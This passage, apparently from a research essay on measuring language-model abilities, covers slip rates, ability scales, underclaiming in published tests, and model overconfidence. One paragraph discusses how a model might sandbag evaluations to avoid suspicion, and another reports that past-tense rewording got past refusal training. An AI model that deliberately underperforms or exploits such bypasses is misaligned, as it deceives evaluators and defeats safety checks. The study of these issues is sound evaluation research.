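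### Low ability or frequent slips?

All these methods have what statisticians call an identification problem. Different combinations of ability and slip rate can produce the same scores, so we can't tell from the scores which combination is right.

Suppose a model gets 54% of a set of questions right, and the answers are too open-ended to guess. It may be able to solve 60% of them and slip on a tenth of those:

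0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54

Or it may be able to solve 90% of them and slip much more often:

0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54

Asking each question twice will separate these two models if the slips are independent, but adding more questions of the same kind won't, however many are added. The first model would give one right and one wrong answer to about 11% of the questions, and the second to about 43%. But if a slip comes from the way the prompt words a question, the model will make the same mistake both times and the two models will again produce identical results, so the evaluator has to vary the prompt too.

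Educational testers can sometimes find the slip rates by testing many people. With one skill and two questions, there are five unknowns: a slip rate and a guess rate for each question, and the share of people who have the skill. The results provide only three independent numbers, because the shares of the four possible patterns of right and wrong answers must add up to 100%. A third question brings the total to seven unknowns and seven independent numbers, which makes a solution possible. *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability* (2017) gives the general conditions a test must meet for such unknowns to be determined.

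This solution relies on the DINA model's assumption that a question has the same slip rate for everyone who has the skill. The assumption is much riskier for AI models, because a prompt format that causes one model to make mistakes may help another.

Prunty and colleagues met another form of the same problem. Their equation combines the margins by which each ability exceeds the question's demand, giving the smallest margin the most weight. It then adds an intercept, α, and converts the total into a probability. Raising all of a model's abilities by 1 and lowering α by 1 leaves every predicted probability unchanged. A low intercept therefore has the same effect as a handicap that makes a model do worse on everything.

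Prunty and colleagues measured the consequences with 20 simulated agents whose abilities they knew. When they estimated a separate intercept for each agent, they recovered its relative strengths and weaknesses well, with a correlation of 0.92 between true and estimated values. But the correlation for overall ability was only 0.12. Their estimates correctly identified which of two agents suited a task better 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

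When Prunty and colleagues fitted one shared intercept for all the simulated agents, the correlation for overall ability rose to 0.98 and the comparisons were right 90% of the time, so they used a shared intercept for the six real models too. But they had built the simulated agents to share an intercept, and they acknowledge that recovering abilities under these conditions doesn't show that the assumptions hold for real models. If the prompts suited Gemini 3.1 Pro better than the other five, the method would count that advantage as ability. Its estimates of what each model is relatively good at are safer, as long as any handicap affects all kinds of question equally.

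An evaluator needs separate evidence of the slip rate, just as linguists who blame a misread sentence on limited memory need separate evidence of that limit. Control questions can provide it, by using the same format as the test but asking for something the model can certainly do. If the model that scored 54% gets 90% of the control questions right, its slip rate is about 0.1 and it can probably solve 60% of the test questions (0.54 / 0.90). If it gets only 60% of the control questions right, it can probably solve 90% of the test questions. The tests of object permanence included control tasks for a similar reason. The estimate will still be too low if a model slips more on hard questions than on easy ones, as models do when small errors build up over a long solution.

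### Does ability lie on a scale?

Even if an evaluator knew every slip rate, the scales might not measure the abilities they are named after. Psychologists call this a question of construct validity. Zhou and colleagues raise it about existing benchmarks. They found, for example, that a civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also depends heavily on several other abilities. The same question applies to the new scales.

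One objection is that a model's abilities do not form a single scale. GPT-5 Pro, for example, was the best model at logic problems but not at the Tower of Hanoi, and one number for "puzzle ability" would hide this difference. Defenders of latent scales reply that they use several scales for this reason.

Several ability scales are hard to tell apart because questions that demand a lot of one ability tend to demand a lot of others. Prunty and colleagues began with 18 abilities. They dropped two because the two AI models that rated the questions hardly agreed about them, and merged the other 16 into eight groups whose demands usually rose and fell together. They point out that abilities grouped this way are not necessarily alike. The eight scales therefore partly reflect how people write test questions, and a single scale may combine abilities that could fail separately in a new task. Questions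 that vary one demand while holding the rest constant would help separate these abilities.

Sometimes having more of a trait makes success less likely. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. These are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average, so the second is the best choice. A very cautious model will take the $10 and a reckless one will gamble on the $500, even if both can do the arithmetic. For such traits, which they call propensities, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues replace the rising curve of item response theory with one that rises and then falls, so that success is most likely within a middle range. They shifted four propensities up and down in six families of models, and predicted success better from abilities and propensities together than from either alone. An evaluator who measured only abilities could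 mistake the cautious model's choice for poor arithmetic.

### Whose difficulty do the scales measure?

People wrote the scales, and their sense of what makes a question hard may not apply to a language model. Prunty and colleagues accept that this could mislead them. A human programmer relies on planning and practised skills, for example, while a model may write the same code by matching patterns from its training. They think only evidence from real use can show where human ratings no longer apply.

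In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) tie the scales even more closely to people. They define a question's level as −log_B(p), where p is the share of the world's population that would get it right and B is a base they estimate for each scale. If B is 10, one person in 100 can answer a question at level 2, and one in 1,000 at level 3. Few tests have results from a sample of all humanity, so they use a language model to extrapolate from groups such as schoolchildren. Defining levels this way makes them easier to understand but doesn't show that they fit machines.

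Romero and colleagues argue that people and AI make correlated errors when researchers find a good measure of difficulty, in reply to the objection that difficulty works differently in the two. Models do worse on longer additions, harder anagrams, and software tasks that take people more time. Zhou and colleagues also made successful predictions on new benchmarks, which suggests that human ratings are informative about what is hard for models.

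This reply holds on average, but there are large exceptions. In Amouyal and colleagues' study, people found garden-path sentences and other complex structures about equally hard, but GPT-5, at its low reasoning setting, scored half as high on the garden-path sentences as on the others. A scale based on human success would put these sentences at nearly the same level and would not reflect the difference. Before relying on human ratings, evaluators should check them against a model's results on each kind of task.

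### Can a good prediction be right for the wrong reason?

A method can predict a model's successes without identifying anything inside the model. On most tasks, the simulated fraudsters behaved as though they had object permanence, so an evaluator who assumed they had it would have predicted those results correctly. The prediction would fail only on a task where the reward had moved since the agent last saw it.

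The predictions by Zhou and colleagues provide even less direct support for their ability scores, because the program that made the predictions learned from the labels on each question and never used the scores. Its accuracy is good evidence that the labels capture something about what makes questions hard for models. But it could also do well if "logical reasoning" were only a name for a group of questions that models tend to get wrong.

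A defender can reply that a company deciding where to use a model needs good predictions, whatever produces them. This is a fair answer as long as the new tasks resemble the old ones.

Researchers can also look for evidence inside the model. In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into thousands of separate features that researchers then label. For each feature, they averaged the model's scores across questions, giving more weight to questions that activated the feature strongly. A low average shows that the model tends to fail on questions that activate that feature, so the method groups failures by the model's internal features instead of by human categories.

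The features are not necessarily abilities, though. Bohacek and colleagues found that the features ten benchmarks activated most in a small Llama model concerned the start of new conversations and English football. A feature can be active because of a question's topic without helping the model to answer it. As with the grammar probes, researchers would have to intervene to find out whether a feature helps. For instance, they could suppress the features linked to logical reasoning and check whether the model's success falls only on questions with high logical demands.

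## Do researchers understate what models can do?

Even a good estimate of a model's ability can mislead readers if researchers leave out which model they tested or how. Readers may then take one model's failure for a limit of AI in general. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) called this kind of mistake underclaiming, which means stating or implying that a model can do less than the evidence shows. Bowman was writing about natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with human language, where many researchers had become too pessimistic after seeing impressive results fail to hold up under closer testing.

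### How old failures become current limits

In 2017, Jia and Liang showed that a simple program could alter reading comprehension questions so that they fooled many of the best systems but not people. The best system they tested scored 81 out of 100 on the original questions and 39 on the harder of two altered sets. By 2019, a newer model scored 69 on the same altered set, halving the error. Bowman found that later papers still cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems".

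Careful studies can also mislead readers, because finding a model's weaknesses takes time and newer models may not share them. Bowman took a random sample of ten papers that analysed language models at a 2021 conference. None tested a model released after summer 2019, and five tested only BERT, from 2018. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a newer model that researchers could have studied with the same methods, got 96%.

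Some researchers build tests entirely from questions that a particular model gets wrong. Suppose a model answers 95% of 10,000 questions correctly, and a researcher keeps the 500 it missed. The model will score 0% on the new test. Two other models might be just as accurate on the original questions, but one that makes its mistakes independently of the first will score about 95% on the new test, while one that shares half of the first model's mistakes will score 50%. Such a test is useful for finding weaknesses, but the scores don't measure ability. Bowman found papers that cited results of this kind without explaining how the researchers had chosen the questions. One of these papers concluded that language models ignore negation.

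Bowman also discusses an argument by Bender and Koller that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, which they define as a relation between language and the world outside it. Bowman accepts the argument under that definition, but points out that it does not predict how well a model will translate or answer questions. Some later papers cited the argument as though it did.

Bowman thought underclaiming was harmful for two main reasons. First, it damages researchers' credibility. If a company sees that its software for screening job applicants does what the company wants, it has little reason to trust a researcher who says such software understands nothing. It may then ignore the same researcher's accurate warning that the software is biased. Second, people can't prepare for the effects of more powerful systems if they don't know how capable the present ones are. Bowman did not measure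 either effect, but the first seems especially likely, since users can check a claim about usefulness more easily than a claim about bias.

### How far behind are published tests?

Bowman relied on examples and small samples. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured the delay across thousands of papers. They searched OpenAlex, a database of scholarly work, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that matched terms such as "LLM" or "ChatGPT", and found 112,303. They then used a DeepSeek model to screen the titles and abstracts, selecting 18,574 papers that tested a named language model on a practical task and reported a numerical result. The main fields were medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning.

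To compare models, Gringras and Salahshoor used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks and gives GPT-5 a score of 150. For each paper they computed

gap = score of the best public model on the test date − score of the best model in the paper

Most papers do not give a test date. For these, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. Suppose a paper came out on 1 December 2025 and its best model scored 132. If the best public model in early June scored 146, the gap is 14 points.

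The median gap between the model a paper tested and the best one available at the time was 10.45 points, across the 12,668 papers for which it could be computed. That is larger than Claude Opus 4.5's 7.9-point lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The best models improved by about 12.5 points a year over most of this period, so the median paper tested a model about ten months behind the best. The gap grew by about four points with each year of publication.

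Many papers left out the conditions of the test as well. Gringras and Salahshoor could obtain the full text of 4,766 papers, and found these rates of disclosure:

| Detail | Papers that reported it, where it applied |
|---|---|
| How the researchers prompted the model | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on | 21.2% |
| When they ran the test | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applied | 1.2% |

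These details can change a result considerably, as Starace found with scaffolds, and small losses compound. If nine settings each reduced a model's score by a tenth, and their effects were independent, the model would keep only 39% of its best score (0.9⁹).

In 52.5% of the abstracts, the conclusions were about AI or language models in general instead of the models tested, and this became more common over time. Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a study that tests GPT-4o mini without reasoning or tools and concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. If a newspaper then reports that AI fails at clinical diagnosis, a doctor who reads the headline can't tell that the researchers tested a small, cheap model.

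The size of the gap depends on the assumed test dates. The median gap would be 14.84 points, or about 14 months of progress, if researchers had tested their models on the day of publication, and 3.83 points if they had tested them a year earlier. For the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median was 3.52 points, or a little over three months. Those papers may come from unusually careful researchers, but their figure is the only one that doesn't rely on assumed dates.

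The index also reduces each model to one number, so it can understate how good a generally weak model is at medicine. Many papers identified the model only as "ChatGPT", which Gringras and Salahshoor counted as an early version of GPT-3.5. When they guessed the version from the date instead, the median fell only to about nine points. A language model made most of the judgments about the papers, and two people checked a small sample.

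Even an exact measure of the gap between the tested models and the best ones would not show how many results understate what AI can do, as Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge. They did not repeat any of the tests, so the best model might have failed them too. Some researchers also have good reason to test an older or cheaper model, for example because a hospital already uses it.

The audit also did not find that researchers who reached negative conclusions had tested weaker models than those who reached positive ones. Their models were 0.29 points stronger, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the same delay matters more for negative results. If an old model passes an exam, newer ones probably can too, but an old model's failure is only weak evidence that newer ones would fail. Developers also tend, as Bowman observed, to check that new models can do what old ones did, while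 few people go back to check old failures. The audit therefore makes it likely that many papers understate what current models can do, though it can't be used to estimate how many.

### Do models know what they can do?

Instead of relying on old papers, researchers can ask a model what it can do. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most models' estimates distinguished easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

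Barkan and colleagues then offered the models a series of nine programming contracts, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. They chose the tasks so that a model could solve about half of them. Accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while perfect judgment would earn 50 cents per contract offered. Even after several failures, all the models still predicted that they would succeed more than half of the time. But the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned to decline more contracts and earned more as a result. The models' choices generally made sense given their own estimates, so their losses came mainly from overconfidence. The researchers had to turn off extended reasoning in these experiments, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its estimate. But in a third experiment with longer tasks, reasoning models predicted their success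 no better than the others.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found larger errors on 100 difficult software tasks. A separate copy of each model estimated the chance of success while the first copy was working, and again when it had finished:

| Model | Actual success | Estimate three-quarters of the way through | Estimate for the finished work |
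|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 17% | 61% |

Claude's estimate of 17% is the only one in the table that was too low. Claude's confidence fell by about as much on tasks it went on to solve as on those it failed, so the low estimate wasn't useful caution.

Newer models are also overconfident. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked open models to predict their success on command-line tasks from two benchmarks. The least overconfident model, GLM-5.2, overestimated its success rate by 13 and 15 percentage points, and the most overconfident, the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, by 38 and 41 points.

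Models underestimate themselves on some easy questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how confident models were in answers they had already given. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles but underconfident on a set of science questions, where they did very well. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) tested 12 models on 38 tasks and found that models' ratings of ability and effort predicted correct answers better than their ratings of confidence. But *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that a model's rating of its own skill, based only on a description of the task, was a comparatively unreliable guide.

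Overconfidence would also make it harder for a model to sandbag precisely. Suppose a model expects to solve 80% of a test, can actually solve 50%, and wants to score 40% to avoid suspicion. It might deliberately fail half the questions and try on the rest, but it would then score only 25%. Barkan and colleagues think evaluators could probably detect a score that far below the target in the models they tested, though a model that knew its own abilities better could avoid the error.

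### What "I can't do that" may mean

Models usually overestimate their chances of success, but one that says it can't do something may still be wrong, because the statement can have at least three causes.

When a model fails to do a task, it may be refusing. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and a model may word its refusal as "I can't help with that" even when it has the knowledge. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) mentions research in which putting a harmful request in the past tense got around this training. Changing the tense does not teach a model anything, so a model that answers the reworded request already had the ability.

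A model's expression of doubt may also come from the style of its training text and reveal little about the task. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) trained small open models on different kinds of first-person reaction. This changed how often the models answered "I don't know" and how readily they gave up on hard problems. In one comparison, the training lowered their stated confidence by 0.7 to 2.3 points on a scale from 1 to 9.

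The model may instead be wrong about itself, as Claude Opus 4.5 was near the end of its software tasks. It could also have learned about its supposed limits from text about older systems. It may have no better access to its own abilities than to its own grammar.

A tester can often find out which explanation is right. If a model refuses a request, the tester can set a harmless task that needs the same skill. If the task is already harmless, they can ask the model to try anyway and score the result. A success shows that the original statement was wrong. A failure is harder to interpret, for the same reasons that other failures are.

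### When scores promise too much

Researchers and companies also make the opposite mistake of claiming more than the evidence supports. Bowman thought hype was a serious problem too, probably worst in company publicity and the media. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, describes an "evaluation gap" between how well AI systems do in tests and in real use.

Some of this gap comes from the tests. Models may have memorized the answers or found shortcuts in multiple-choice questions. Automatic scoring can also miss much of what a job involves. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which an AI agent wrote working code, but people still had to do a lot of work on its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. In another study, AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower on complex tasks, although they believed the tools were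 speeding them up. That study is from 2025, so it doesn't measure how much current tools help, but it shows that users can badly misjudge a tool's effect on their work.

In the clearest example, researchers trained models to sound warmer. The models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points in areas such as medical advice and conspiracy theories, but their benchmark scores stayed about the same. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise reports consistent gaps between what benchmarks suggest AI agents can do and what the agents do reliably in real work. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns that organizations can end up treating benchmark scores as a justification for using a system.

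Bengio and colleagues also illustrate the risk of underclaiming. In February 2026 they listed things that most experts agreed general-purpose AI could not do. The list included mathematics that requires novel insight, and that entry is now out of date. They also wrote that the best systems succeeded half of the time on software tasks lasting just over two hours. In early 2026, METR estimated the same measure at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that reviews like theirs are snapshots of a fast-moving field.

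A single test can lead people to understate a model's ability and overstate its usefulness. For example, a model that solves 60% of a set of programming tasks might solve 80% with better tools, so it would be wrong to conclude that 60% is the most it can solve. Its code might still need so much revision that it saves a company no time, so it would also be wrong to expect it to do 60% of a programmer's work.

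### Which mistake costs more?

For a safety evaluator, understating a dangerous ability is usually the worse mistake. Suppose that clearing a dangerous model would do 100 times as much harm as restricting a harmless one. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, the evaluator should restrict it whenever 100p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above about 1%. A few failed attempts at a dangerous task will rarely justify being about 99% confident that the model is safe. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. But overstating danger can delay useful products, and repeated false alarms may lead people to ignore a real one.

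A buyer usually loses more from an overstated claim than from an understated one, especially where errors are expensive or hard to notice. If a company had automatically accepted all code that the reviewing model in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment rated at least 70% likely to be correct, it would have accepted 72% of the faulty solutions. Telling the model to look for bugs would have reduced this to 45%, still far too many for most purposes. An understated claim may lead the buyer to pass up a useful product, but a small trial on the buyer's own work can correct it. Understatement matters more if competitors adopt the product first, or if the alternative is a slow and error-prone process.

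Scientists have less reason to prefer understating what models can do to overstating it, because both errors lead to bad explanations. A linguist who believes that language models can't interpret doubly nested sentences may build a theory to explain a failure that GPT-5 hardly ever shows. Another who takes a high score as proof of grammatical knowledge may try to explain knowledge that the model doesn't have, because it used a shortcut. Claims that understate models' abilities may last longer, though, if researchers keep citing old failures without testing new models.

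### How to word a capability claim

Bowman proposes that anyone who reports a failure should name the kind of model that failed, say whether it was much less capable than the best available, and say whether someone had designed the test to trick it or a similar model. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a checklist of 13 items. The three most important are the exact version of the model, the level of capability the claim is about, and whether reasoning was on. They estimate that reporting these three would take about two sentences in most papers.

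Take a poor sentence such as "Model X cannot fix software bugs." A better version, with invented details, would be:

> In November 2026 we tested Model X (September 2026 version) on 40 bugs chosen at random from open-source projects. We set reasoning to high and gave the model a code editor and two million tokens per attempt. It fixed none of the bugs in five attempts at each. We had already spent two weeks improving the prompt and tools on 20 other bugs. At least two publicly available models were more capable than Model X.

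Readers can now see that nobody picked the bugs because a model had failed on them, and they can judge whether two weeks of work was enough. They can also work out how strong the evidence is. If a model can fix a proportion p of such bugs within five attempts, the chance that it fixes none of n randomly chosen bugs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest value of p that the result leaves reasonably plausible:

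p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 40 bugs, p is about 7%, so the model might still be able to fix one bug in 14 under these conditions. With only five bugs, p would be about 45%, and "cannot" would describe the result very poorly. The calculation uses 40 trials instead of 200 because a model that fails to fix a bug once is likely to fail again for the same reason.

An abstract has less room, but researchers can still write, "Model X (September 2026 version), using high reasoning effort and a code editor, fixed none of 40 randomly chosen software bugs."
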